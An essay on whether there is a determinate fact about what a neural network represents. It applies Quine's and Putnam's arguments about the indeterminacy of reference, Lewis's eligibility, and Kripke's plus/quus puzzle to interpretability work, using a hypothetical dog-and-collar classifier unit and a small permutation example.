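# Is there a determinate fact about what a neural network represents?

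## What does it mean to say that a network represents something?

An artificial neural network is a computing system that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers who study the inside of such networks often report that some internal state represents a dog, a position on a game board or the truth of a sentence. But philosophers have argued since the 1960s that all the facts about a speaker or a brain might not settle what the speaker's words, or the brain's states, stand for. Whether the same is true of a network depends partly on what "represents" means, and engineers and philosophers mean different things by it.

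### How a network turns inputs into outputs

A network consists of layers of simple units, or "neurons", with a numerical weight on each connection between them. A photo enters as a list of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by the weights on its incoming connections, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. For instance, inputs of 0.8 and 0.3 with weights of 2 and −1 give a sum of 1.3. One common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. The last layer gives the output, which in an image classifier is a score for each possible label.

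As Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), during training a loss function measures how badly the network does on its task, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that loss. Over millions or billions of examples, these adjustments produce a network that does the task well. A language model learns from text in the same way. Its input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a probability for each possible next token. No one assigns meanings to the units between input and output. The loss depends only on the outputs, so the intermediate activations can take any form that helps to get the outputs right.

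### The dog and the collar

A hypothetical case shows how much this leaves open. Engineers train a classifier on 1,000 photos to tell dogs from everything else. All 500 dog photos show a collar, and none of the others do. After training, they pick out one internal unit whose activity raises the score for "dog" and test it on new photos.

| New photos | Share on which the unit is active |
|---|---|
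| Dogs with collars | 95% |
| Dogs without collars | 40% |
| Cats with collars | 70% |
| Wolves (no collars) | 5% |

"Dog" is the natural label for this unit and fits its activity on nearly all the collared dogs and hardly any wolves, but the unit is inactive on most dogs without collars, and a cat with a collar activates it more often than a bare-necked dog does. It may stand for collars instead, but that doesn't explain why it is active on 40% of bare-necked dogs. "Collar on fur" has the same problem, and it differs from "collar" only in cases like a collar on a shop counter, which nobody has tested. The unit might also stand for a pixel pattern, such as a dark band across a rough texture, which a collar usually produces and a shadow on a dog's neck sometimes does. One could probably find a pattern that fits all four figures, because there are so many to choose from.

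The remaining possibility is that the unit represents a fact about the task, namely that the label "dog" is correct. Every training photo for which that label was correct showed a dog with a collar on its fur, and no other training photo showed a dog or a collar, so these conditions never occurred separately.

### Vehicle, content and attitude

Philosophers of mind distinguish between a representation's vehicle and its content, which helps clarify disputes about such a unit. The *vehicle* is the physical or computational item that does the representing, such as a unit, a direction in the space of possible activations, or a circuit. The *content* is the thing, property or state of affairs that the vehicle represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a forum post that introduces the distinction to interpretability researchers, ties it to two separate research questions. Whether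 a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things is a question about content, while which layer holds the curve detectors is a question about vehicles.

Researchers often confuse the two because they call both "features". The forum post notes that the same well-known papers sometimes use the word for something inside the network, which weights connect to other features, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a dog's snout. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, also trace the confusion to this double use of the word. The distinction matters for the collar case because the engineers there fully understand the vehicle, and can read off its activation for any photo, but disagree about its content.

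Describing a representation's vehicle and content does not yet attribute a *propositional attitude*, a state such as belief or desire that relates a whole system to a proposition. As Williams and colleagues point out, believing that the house is on fire is quite different from intending to make it so, though the proposition is the same. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, limits the discussion to "subpersonal" representation, in which a component of a system represents a property of an input. A unit could represent dogs in this sense inside a classifier that has no beliefs, just as part of someone's visual system may register an edge without that person having any beliefs about edges.

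### Two senses of "representation"

Harding notes a usage, ubiquitous in machine learning, that counts any intermediate activation as a representation. Yetman (2025) says in *Representation in large language models* that this usage is so liberal that it no longer marks out a useful theoretical kind. Yetman cites the philosopher William Ramsey, who complained that "representation" was coming to mean no more than "causally relevant to the processing", which Ramsey called "an utterly vacuous outlook".

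That is a little unfair to the engineers. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) defend the loose sense for its own purposes, because it lets people describe how early layers of an image network pick out edges and later ones respond to parts of objects, and how well a model compresses its data. They object to moving from this sense to a richer one without justification, as when researchers observe that different models develop similar internal encodings and conclude that the models are converging on the structure of reality. The loose sense cannot support that conclusion. It also makes the collar case uninteresting, since the unit is an internal encoding whichever of the five contents we assign to it.

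In the richer sense that philosophers use, a state represents something only if it is about that thing, the system uses it accordingly, and it can be wrong. Harding turns these conditions into criteria for networks, called Information, Use and Misrepresentation.

Information alone is cheap. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) observes, and no cognitive system need be anywhere near. The usual measure is mutual information. In Yetman's notation,

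I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X), the entropy of X, is the average surprise in learning its value, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows Y. Suppose the engineers test the collar unit on 100 collared dogs and 100 wolves. It is active on 95 of the dogs and 5 of the wolves, so on half of the photos, and its entropy is 1 bit. For someone who knows which animal is in the picture the remaining entropy is about 0.29 bits. The unit therefore carries about 0.71 bits of information about whether the animal is a dog. But every dog in this set wears a collar and no wolf does, so the unit carries exactly the same 0.71 bits about collars. Mutual information is also symmetrical, as Yetman notes: the animal carries as much information about the unit as the unit does about the animal, and nobody supposes that dogs represent units.

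Requiring that the information be used narrows this down. Yetman gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it. A traveller who navigates with the map relies only on the information about streets, while someone who mops up spilt milk with it relies on neither kind of information. To meet the requirement, the system's behaviour must depend on the state in a way that makes sense given the state's content.

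Millière and Buckner describe how researchers can test for this in a real network, using grammatical number as an example. A language model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is" seems to be tracking that the subject is plural. Researchers look for the information by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict "singular" or "plural" from the model's activations. They test whether the model uses the information by erasing it, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and checking whether the model begins to get its verbs wrong. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study by Lasri and colleagues in which erasing number information impaired subject-verb agreement. This is good evidence that the model relied on the information, whereas a successful probe would have shown only that the activations contained it.

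The possibility of error is harder to establish. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes information, in the sense of what one can learn from a thing's causal history, which is always true, from representation, which may be false. If the collar unit represented whatever activates it, a collared cat could never cause an error, because the unit would represent collared cats too. This is the disjunction problem, the question of why a state means "dog" rather than "dog or collared cat". Calling the unit's activity on the cat an error requires a standard of correctness, which the figures in the table do not provide.

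*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) works through an example in which the task sets the standard of correctness. A network must judge whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. One internal variable tracks whether the second pair matches, for example whether two faces wear the same expression. If a variant of the network treats a mismatched pair as matched and then gives the wrong answer, it is natural to say that it misrepresented the pair and that this helps explain the error. The reasoning is persuasive, but it assumes that the inputs stand for faces, and the internal variable gets its content from the contents already assigned to the inputs and outputs.

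Probes have a similar limit. If a language model wrongly produces a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can check whether a probe classifies the activation as plural, then shift the activation towards "singular" and see whether this corrects the verb. Millière and Buckner accept a positive result as evidence of misrepresentation, but only if a theory has already supplied the standard of correctness. They say that probing and erasing alone cannot distinguish a representation from a mere causal intermediary. The forum dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* opens with the complaint that most interpretability work does not handle this difficulty at all.

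Yetman leaves the capacity for error out of the definition of representation, because misrepresentation can go with success and accurate representation with failure. A driver with a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly will do well on the highways, and someone who systematically reads a good map upside down will get lost every time. Both points are right, and they count against using error on its own to explain failure. But the first example assumes that maps can misrepresent, since the driver's map gets most of the city wrong. Yetman gives up only the requirement that one establish a capacity for error before calling something a representation.

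The two senses may differ in more than strictness. Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue in a 2026 paper, which Sprevak and Fallon summarise in *Intro to the Symposium*, that AI research has its own concept of representation, which differs from those in cognitive science and scientific modelling in content, ability to misrepresent and use. If they are right, a finding about "representations" in an AI paper does not automatically bear on whether a network has states with content in the philosopher's sense. From here on, "represents" has the philosophical sense.

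### Three ways for a question to stay open

*Underdetermination* means that the available evidence does not settle which answer is right, though one may be. A program that gives the correct product for every pair of numbers up to 12 × 12 might be multiplying or reading from a stored table, and investigators cannot tell which from those products alone. Asking the program for 13 × 12 would help, since the table would have no entry for it.

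*Indeterminacy* is a deeper problem, because even all the facts together do not settle the answer. For example, Shakespeare's play implies that Lady Macbeth has nursed a baby but does not specify how many children she had, and there are no facts about her beyond the play.

*Vagueness* involves borderline cases. A cross between a husky and a wolf, for example, may be neither clearly a dog nor clearly not one. Vagueness might explain some of the collar unit's behaviour, but it is not the source of the dispute about the unit's content. A collared tabby clearly wears a collar and clearly is not a dog, so "collar" applies and "dog" does not, even though the case is not borderline.

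In practice it can be hard to tell underdetermination from indeterminacy. Interpretability researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's activations down into many directions, in the hope that each one will make sense by itself. Depending on how they set it up, they find fewer, coarser directions or more numerous, finer ones. Williams and colleagues report that researchers tend to treat this variation as underdetermination, a sign that they have not yet found the true decomposition. Williams and colleagues doubt that a single true decomposition exists.

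In the collar case, too, some of the uncertainty is just missing evidence. The engineers could find out whether the unit needs fur by testing it on photos of collars on shop counters. But even if they knew the unit's activation on every possible photo and its every effect on the output, they could still ask whether it stands for dogs and is often wrong, or stands for some pixel pattern and is rarely wrong. The training history or the unit's role in the network might settle that question. If nothing does, what the unit represents is indeterminate.

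### Where an answer could be open

The vehicle in the collar case may not be a single unit. Suppose that a second unit is active mainly on dogs without collars. The sum of the two activations might track dogs far better than either does alone, which would make a direction across both units a better candidate for the vehicle. In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory argues that we should not expect a single answer, because in a language model directions can carry content, and so can distances between activations where the network has an operation that uses those distances. Mallory also distinguishes the content stored in a network's weights from the content of the activations that pass through it. The choice of vehicle matters to the other questions because different vehicles may well have different contents.

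Even if the vehicle and content are determinate, the attitude might not be. The collar unit might work as a report that a dog is present or as an instruction to output "dog", and in such a simple classifier there may be no difference between the two. The distinction matters more in a language model, where a state whose content is that the user is satisfied could be an estimate of how the conversation is going or something closer to a goal.

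We must also ask whose representation, or whose belief, it is. After its first training on text, a language model is a *base model*, which continues a passage plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training, which includes training on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, makes it act like a helpful assistant, so users seem to be dealing with a particular character. Developers may then connect the model to databases and other software to make an agent. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes that users are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware.

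One of these candidates can represent something that another does not. When a base model continues a flat-earther's speech, the speaker in the text believes that the earth is flat, but it does not follow that the model does. An agent that keeps a customer's address in an external file and looks it up when needed might count as having a belief about the address, even though the network's weights do not encode it.

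## Could a network's words refer to other things with nothing else changed?

The engineers in the collar case could tell "dog" from "collar" by finding a collar without a dog. But no photo could show them whether a unit represents dogs or undetached dog parts, such as a left ear, because wherever there is a dog there is also an undetached part of one. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine used a case of this kind in *Word and Object* (1960) to argue that there is no fact about which things a word refers to. Hilary Putnam later popularized a more general argument, that all the words of a language could change their referents together while every true sentence stayed true.

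### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Quine imagines a translator among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and a local speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that it means "rabbit" and tests this by asking "Gavagai?" in front of various things and noting whether the speaker agrees. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, the only evidence Quine allows is the speaker's dispositions to accept or reject whole sentences under given sensory stimulations. A speaker who accepts "There's a rabbit" under some stimulation will also accept "There's an undetached rabbit part". The evidence therefore supports both translations equally well.

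The translator might point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Someone who means rabbits should say yes, and someone who means rabbit parts should say no. But the translator first has to translate "is the same as", and the local phrase might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case someone who means rabbit parts will say yes too. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to improve on this test, while Christopher Hookway argued that the translator can always adjust the translation further to fit the result.

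So far this is only underdetermination. Quine gets to indeterminacy by adding that only physical facts could settle what a word refers to, and that the relevant physical facts are about observable behaviour. Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation would remain open even after we had settled on a complete theory of nature. That reply needs the behavioural premise, because a complete theory of nature would describe the speaker's brain, and Quine has to explain why facts about the brain don't settle the translation. The premise is even harder to defend for a network, since engineers can read every weight.

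Quine came to prefer another argument over the one about rabbits. It uses a *proxy function*, a rule that pairs each object with a substitute and never gives two objects the same substitute. Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, quotes Quine's instructions to reinterpret each predicate that was true of an object as true of that object's substitute. Putnam's version uses a *permutation*, a proxy function that only reshuffles the objects already under discussion.

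### A permutation worked in full

A small language describes a world of three things: Rex the dog, Tibbles the cat, and Polly the parrot. The language has a name for each and two predicates, "is a dog" and "chases". Rex chases Tibbles, Tibbles chases Polly, and there is no other chasing. The *extension* of a predicate is the set of things, or ordered pairs of things, that it is true of.

Let π be the permutation that takes Rex to Tibbles, Tibbles to Polly, and Polly to Rex. We get the permuted interpretation by applying π to everything that the names and predicates stand for.

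| Expression | Standard interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Rex" | Rex | Tibbles |
| "Tibbles" | Tibbles | Polly |
| "Polly" | Polly | Rex |
| "is a dog" | {Rex} | {Tibbles} |
| "chases" | {(Rex, Tibbles), (Tibbles, Polly)} | {(Tibbles, Polly), (Polly, Rex)} |

"Rex is a dog" is true on the standard interpretation. On the permuted one, "Rex" names Tibbles, and Tibbles is in the new extension of "is a dog", so the sentence is still true. "Polly is a dog" was false, and it stays false because "Polly" now names Rex, who is not in the new extension. "Rex chases Tibbles" stays true because it now concerns the pair (Tibbles, Polly), which is in the new extension of "chases". "Polly chases Rex" now concerns the pair (Rex, Tibbles). Rex does chase Tibbles, but the pair is not in the new extension, so the sentence stays false. There are twelve sentences of this simple form,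 three with "is a dog" and nine with "chases", and the other eight also keep their truth values.

The general proof is short. Write I(n) for what a name n stands for on the standard interpretation and I(F) for the extension of a predicate F. On the permuted interpretation n stands for π(I(n)), and the extension of F is the set of all π(x) such that x is in I(F). Then

"n is F" is true on the permuted interpretation

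⇔ π(I(n)) is in the permuted extension of F

⇔ I(n) is in I(F)

⇔ "n is F" is true on the standard interpretation.

The middle step works because π never sends two objects to the same object. If π(I(n)) is in the permuted extension, it is the image of something in I(F), which can only be I(n). The same reasoning applies to pairs.

The truth value of a longer sentence built with "not", "and", "or" or "if" depends only on the truth values of its parts, and those haven't changed. "Some dog chases something" is true on the standard interpretation because of Rex, and on the permuted one because of π(Rex), which is Tibbles. In general, if an object fits a description such as "chases something" on the standard interpretation, its image under π fits it on the permuted one. Every object is the image of exactly one object, so a "some" sentence has an example on one interpretation exactly when it has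 one on the other, and the same goes for counterexamples to an "every" sentence. So every sentence in the language keeps its truth value.

### What changes and what stays the same

The two interpretations also give "Rex is a dog" the same truth value in other possible situations, provided that "is a dog" on the permuted interpretation means "is the image under π of a dog". If Rex had been a wolf, the sentence would be false on the standard interpretation. It would also be false on the permuted one, where "Rex" names Tibbles, because Tibbles is the image of Rex and Rex would not be a dog. On both interpretations, the sentence is true in exactly those situations in which Rex is a dog, so its *truth conditions*, the situations in which it is true, are the same. Only the reference of its parts differs, so reference could be indeterminate even if truth conditions were completely determinate.

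The conclusion that reference *is* indeterminate depends on the premise that nothing fixes what words refer to except the need to get whole sentences right. J. Robert G. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, therefore directs the argument at "interpretationism", the view that a word refers to whatever the correct theory of the language assigns to it, where the theory's correctness depends on facts about sentences. People who think that each word has its own direct tie to the world don't accept the premise.

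Reynolds objects that the evidence for the two interpretations isn't equal. Suppose a proxy function takes London to Everest, Everest to the moon and the moon to London. "London is foggy" now means, in effect, that Everest is the substitute for a foggy thing. Someone who stopped believing that Everest exists would still accept the ordinary sentence but would no longer accept the one about Everest. Since Quine tests translations by what prompts people to accept sentences, the ordinary translation does better. This is a good objection to Quine's claim about evidence, but it doesn't affect the proof, which concerns only truth values.

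Quine also argued for the more alarming conclusion that truth conditions are indeterminate. Two translators might match all of a speaker's observation sentences and still attribute different theories to the speaker, so that the same sentence is true on one translation and false on the other. Robert Kirk objected that this argument works only if we assume from the start that a translation is correct as long as it matches the observation sentences. Even if Kirk is wrong, the permutation doesn't support Quine's conclusion, because it doesn't change any sentence's truth conditions.

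### Looking inside the network

Suppose the sentences about Rex, Tibbles and Polly are outputs of a language model. Someone asks it "Does Rex chase Tibbles?" and it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.97. If we interpret the words of both the question and the answer in the permuted way, "Yes" is still the right answer. The probability is also still 0.97, because the network computes with tokens and the permutation changes only what the words refer to. The same is true for every other prompt, so the model would get the same score on any test of its knowledge. Even all of the model's outputs together therefore give us no reason to prefer one interpretation over the other.

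Suppose the engineers also know every weight and the activations that every possible input would produce. They find a direction that is active when the text is about Rex, another that is active for "dog", and a circuit that combines the two to raise the probability of "Yes". Under the permutation, the "Rex" direction stands for Tibbles, the "dog" direction has the new extension, and the circuit still leads from truths to truths. A full description of the weights and activations relates numbers to tokens and to other numbers. It contains nothing about any animal, so it gives no reason to take "Rex" to refer to Rex rather than Tibbles.

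Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, raises the same problem about brains. Some cognitive scientists supposed that the brain computes in an inner language, and that its understanding of this language consists entirely in its program for using it. Putnam points out that such a program "refers only to what is inside the computer", so it is a mystery how the inner predicates come to be true of anything outside.

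Facts about a network's internals can still rule out some interpretations. They can show that the network uses one state for two synonyms, or that it treats "same" as identity in its inferences rather than as some looser relation. Quine's translator could only guess these things from behaviour. But the permutation reassigns the referents of both the words and the internal states, so no amount of detail about how the words and states relate to each other can rule it out.

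Asking the model what it means doesn't settle the question either. An answer such as "By 'Rex' I mean Rex, not Tibbles" is one more output, and it is also true on the permuted interpretation if we permute "mean" along with everything else. Several of Quine's critics, including John Searle and Simon Blackburn, say that indeterminacy can't be right because people know what they mean by their own words. This objection has some force when English speakers consider their own use of "rabbit". To apply it to a language model, we would first have to establish that the model's words about its own meaning refer to what they seem to refer to.

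If the engineers only want to know whether the model's answers are true, the permutation doesn't matter, because it leaves the truth conditions unchanged. But labeling one direction "Rex" and another "dog" assigns content to individual parts of what the model represents, and the permutation changes what those parts refer to.

### Making every consistent output true

A permutation keeps false sentences false as well as true ones true. Another argument, first set out by Putnam (1977) in *Realism and Reason*, reinterprets a theory so that even its false sentences become true. It is directed against the view that a theory could be ideal by every standard we have and still be false. The argument starts with a theory that is consistent, simple and right in all its predictions about what people observe. The theory implies that there are infinitely many things, and the world does contain infinitely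 many. A theorem of mathematical logic guarantees that such a theory has a *model*, a structure of objects and relations in which all its sentences are true, with exactly as many objects as the world has. We can therefore pair the model's objects one-to-one with the things in the world, and reinterpret each predicate as true of the things paired with its instances. Every sentence of the theory is then true of the world.

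Putnam asks what could make this interpretation wrong. It agrees with all the observations, which he calls "operational constraints", and with the theory itself, which he calls "theoretical constraints". If nothing else helps determine what the words refer to, the ideal theory cannot be false.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, notes that the argument needs very little mathematics, that M. H. A. Newman had anticipated it in 1928, and that it doesn't need the theory to be ideal. Lewis writes that "(almost) any world can satisfy (almost) any theory", provided that the theory is consistent and the world is big enough. So a language model's outputs could serve as the theory, if they are consistent. Suppose a model consistently outputs sentences saying that Polly is a dog, that Rex and Tibbles are not, and that nobody chases anybody. If "is a dog" is true of Polly alone and "chases" is true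 of nothing, all of these sentences are true. A model that hallucinated consistently would always be right, and nothing would count as misrepresentation. This reinterpretation changes the sentences' truth conditions as well as what their words refer to, since the sentences are no longer true in the situations we expected.

How much reference can vary depends on which observations we hold fixed. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam first fixes words such as "red" and "touches" for everything people can observe, which leaves only words for unobservable things free to vary. If we fix only the sense data, "cat" and "dog" can vary too. A network's equivalent of sense data is its input. For a text-only model the input consists of tokens, so fixing it does not connect "cat" with cats. An interpreter could do better by matching sentences to the circumstances in which a speaker uses them, as Donald Davidson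 and David Lewis proposed. This can rule out the interpretation on which the model never errs, but it can't rule out the permutation, which preserves every such match.

### Causes and "just more theory"

A natural reply is that "Rex" refers to Rex because Rex caused people to use the name. Rex was there when the owner chose it, and others picked it up from the owner. Tibbles was not involved, so the permuted interpretation is wrong.

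Putnam answers that offering a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory". Suppose we add the sentence "Rex caused people to use 'Rex'". On the permuted interpretation "Rex" names Tibbles, but "caused" now stands for a permuted relation that holds between Tibbles and the use of the name, so the sentence stays true. Putnam thinks we can't insist that "caused" means causation unless something has already fixed what "caused" refers to, and how reference gets fixed was the original question.

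Lewis replies that a causal constraint requires an interpretation to assign to "Rex" the thing that really caused the use of the name, not just to make the sentence about causes true. A fairground sign might say that riders must be over 1.4 metres tall. A child of 1.2 metres could make "I am over 1.4 metres tall" true by taking "metre" to mean something shorter, but would still be too short for the ride. Similarly, the permuted interpretation makes our causal theory true without meeting the condition the theory describes.

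A sceptic can still ask what fixes the reference of the words Lewis uses to state the condition. Lewis grants that nobody can win that argument under the sceptic's rules, because any answer consists of more words, but he points out that the answer may still be correct. He traces the disagreement to Putnam's assumption that we fix reference by what we say and intend: "We interpret our languages or nothing does," as Putnam puts it. If reference depends partly on relations that hold whether or not anyone describes them, reinterpreting the descriptions doesn't change those relations.

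Lewis has the stronger argument. Putnam shows that no set of sentences fixes its own reference, but this result is about descriptions, not causes. Lewis's reply does imply, however, that we can't determine what a network's words refer to by studying only the network. We can learn from the weights what the network does with "Rex", but to learn what caused people to use the name, we have to look at the world that the training text came from.

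### Are some things easier to refer to?

Lewis's own preferred constraint is on the referents. Most possible classes are jumbles, such as the class containing the coffee in a cup, a nearby sparrow and a left shoe. A few follow real similarities in nature, which makes them more "eligible" for words to refer to. Eligibility comes in degrees. Silver things are a better class than metal things, which are better than green things, which are better than "grue" things (green before a certain date and blue afterwards). The best interpretation balances the eligibility of the referents against the truth of what speakers say. A permutation that scattered the dogs among chairs, cats and planets would make "is a dog" refer to a jumble, and Lewis could reject it for that reason.

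This may not settle Quine's original example, since Lewis concedes in a footnote that undetached rabbit parts seem hardly less eligible than rabbits. Lewis is untroubled by such moderate indeterminacy, in which the rival interpretations have much in common.

Williams raises a harder objection, which concerns how Lewis measures eligibility. For Lewis, the most eligible properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less eligible the longer their definitions in those terms. A definition of "dog" in terms of particles would be enormously long, and a permuted predicate would usually need an even longer one, because the permutation must be described too. But a deviant interpretation doesn't have to be defined by permuting the standard one.

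The words in the language of the three animals can be interpreted as referring to numbers. Let "Rex" name 0, "Tibbles" name 1 and "Polly" name 2. Let "is a dog" mean "is zero" and "chases" mean "is one less than". Then "Rex chases Tibbles" is true because 0 is one less than 1, "Tibbles chases Polly" is true because 1 is one less than 2, and "chases" holds of no other pair. Every sentence keeps its truth value. If we count basic arithmetic as natural vocabulary, as Williams does for the sake of argument, these definitions are much shorter than any definition of dogs or chasing in terms of particles. So by Lewis's measure the numerical interpretation is better, and "Rex" refers determinately to zero.

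A real language has far more words and truths, and its arithmetical interpretation might be a gigantic list. Williams considers a community whose common-sense theory of the world doesn't require infinitely many things to exist. The list for that theory is therefore finite, and its length depends on the theory, not on physics. In some possible worlds that look just like ours, quarks consist of smaller particles, which consist of still smaller ones, and so on. Each extra layer lengthens the physical definition of "dog" but not the list, so in some of these worlds the list is shorter than the definition. People there would live just as we do, but their words would refer to numbers. Williams calls such worlds "Pythagorean" and adds that, for all we know, ours is one of them.

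The objection applies to the version of Lewis's view on which reference only has to make common-sense theory true, and it assumes that perfectly natural properties exist only at the bottom level of physics. Williams suggests dropping that assumption, and *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) discusses such a repair under the name "macronaturalism". If being a dog can be natural in its own right, extra layers of particles don't count against it. This seems the most promising way to save the idea, though we could then no longer tell from physics which properties are natural. Philosophers also disagree about whether Lewis held the view at all. According to *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, naturalness matters in Lewis's actual theory only through its part in rationality, and the familiar version is at best a useful shortcut.

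### Which replies are open to a network?

Eligibility depends on the things referred to, regardless of who or what refers to them, so if it helps to fix reference for people, it can do so for a network too. But an interpretation also needs a body of sentences to make true, and for a language model it isn't obvious which sentences these are. The same base model will continue both a geographer's lecture and a flat-earther's speech. An interpretation chosen to make both true will do badly, and to choose between them we have to decide which outputs express the model's own view.

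Putnam's own solution is more demanding. He holds that understanding a language means having mastered ways of verifying its sentences, so there is no gap between using a word and knowing what it refers to. A robot that can go and look for the cat has at least some way of verifying sentences about it. A model that takes only text can check those sentences only against more text, so it is doubtful whether his solution could ever cover the model's words for physical things.

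The causal reply requires a network to have the right connections to things outside it. A camera provides fairly direct ones. A text-only model is connected to dogs through people who saw them and wrote about them, and its words may get their reference from those people. Grindrod (2024) defends a view of this sort in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. The paper draws on Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's point that if meaning depends partly on things outside a system, inspecting its inner workings may not settle whether its outputs mean anything.

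## Is there a fact about which rule a network has learned?

The permutation of Rex, Tibbles and Polly changes what the words refer to, but not which answers are right. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents an argument, drawn from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, that even the right answer to a simple sum is not settled. Kripke applied it to computing machines as well as people, and philosophers have since applied it to language models.

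### Plus and quus

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic tells you that the answer should have been 5, because what you meant by "plus" in the past was a different function, which Kripke calls "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum you have done fits both functions. If you have added larger numbers, the sceptic can raise the threshold, since there are always larger numbers you haven't added. The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 make 125, and disputes only whether you meant addition when you said "plus". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic also lets you appeal to any fact about your mind and behaviour, and assumes you remember all of them perfectly. If none of these facts determines that you meant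 addition, what you meant is indeterminate.

The sceptic can also challenge the reply that you learned a general procedure. On this reply, you add x and y by counting out x marbles, counting out y more, pushing the heaps together and counting the result. The sceptic can say that by "count" you meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that it gives 5 for any heap made by combining two heaps when either had 57 or more marbles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes the resulting regress, in which any instruction for interpreting the previous one can itself be interpreted in a deviant way.

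Another reply is that what you meant depends on what you were disposed to say. You would have answered 125 if anyone had asked, so you meant plus. Kripke objects that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, and a version of quus that differs from addition only for those numbers fits all your dispositions. People are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions determine what Smith means by "plus", 28 is correct and Smith never gets a sum wrong. Kripke's main objection is that dispositions concern what you will say, whereas meaning addition concerns what you should say. Philosophers still argue about whether meaning is normative in this way, but the other two objections don't depend on whether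 it is.

Simon Blackburn tried to answer the point about finitude with an example. A glass is disposed to break if dropped on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there, so perhaps people are disposed to give the right answers to sums they could never finish. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could break there without any change in its nature, whereas the person might need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that, the person could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't show that they have the potential to be world champion, or that they are disposed to give the right answers to the sums.

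Lewis answers the problem differently, with a constraint on reference that favors more natural meanings. Quaddition is less eligible to be meant than addition because it is addition with an exception, or "worse by a disjunction", as Lewis puts it. But Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that applies both to physical properties, where it can explain similarities and laws, and to mathematical functions.

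### Machines that break down

A machine seems an easier case because we can open it up. Kripke discussed machines in a long footnote to the book and in lectures in 1984, and *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) reconstructs his argument from a transcript. Kripke argued against the theory that the mind relates to the brain as a program relates to the computer that runs it.

A machine with limited storage can't multiply every pair of numbers. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as the function that gives the product for numbers below some N and zero otherwise, where N is greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. Everything the machine will ever do is consistent with both multiplication and nultiplication. Asking what it would do with unlimited memory and no breakdowns doesn't settle which function it computes, because whether a machine has broken down depends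 on which program it is supposed to be running. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (Buechner 2011) describes a circle in which we have to idealise a machine's behaviour to know what function it computes, but can't idealise it without already knowing the function.

A commenter on Feser's blog post *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012) gives a more ordinary example. Computers store numbers in registers of fixed size, and when a sum is too big it wraps around. An 8-bit register holds the numbers from 0 to 255, so 200 + 100 comes out as 44. That is an error if the machine is supposed to add, but correct if it is supposed to add modulo 256, starting again from zero each time it reaches 256. Two engineers could agree about every voltage in the circuit and still disagree about which operation the machine is supposed to perform.

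In practice, people would ask what the designers intended. Kripke accepts that this works for ordinary computers, but says it wouldn't for a machine that "just fell from the sky". It also wouldn't work for the brain, which nobody designed.

Stabler argues in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987) that the usual account of physical computation needs only a small addition to escape the circle. Buechner argues in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* (2018) that the problem is serious enough to threaten the usual definition of a computer.

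### What the weights settle

The case for a determinate fact is stronger for a trained network than for Smith or the machine from the sky. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that reads at most 1,000 of them at a time has about 10^4,699 possible prompts. Nobody could try them all, but the weights determine the next-token probabilities the model would give for each one. If it answers 5 whenever a number is 57 or more, that is a fact about the network, and a few tests would reveal it.

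The sceptic can still ask about sums too long to fit into a prompt. The network computes nothing for those, so to say that it "really" adds them we would have to say how to extend it. We can't extend a person's brain to the size of the universe, but engineers can sometimes run a network on longer inputs than it was built for, and they can do so in several ways. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, note that success on longer sums depends strongly on how a model encodes the positions of digits. Two extensions of the same network might therefore give different answers, and I don't see what would make one of them the correct extension.

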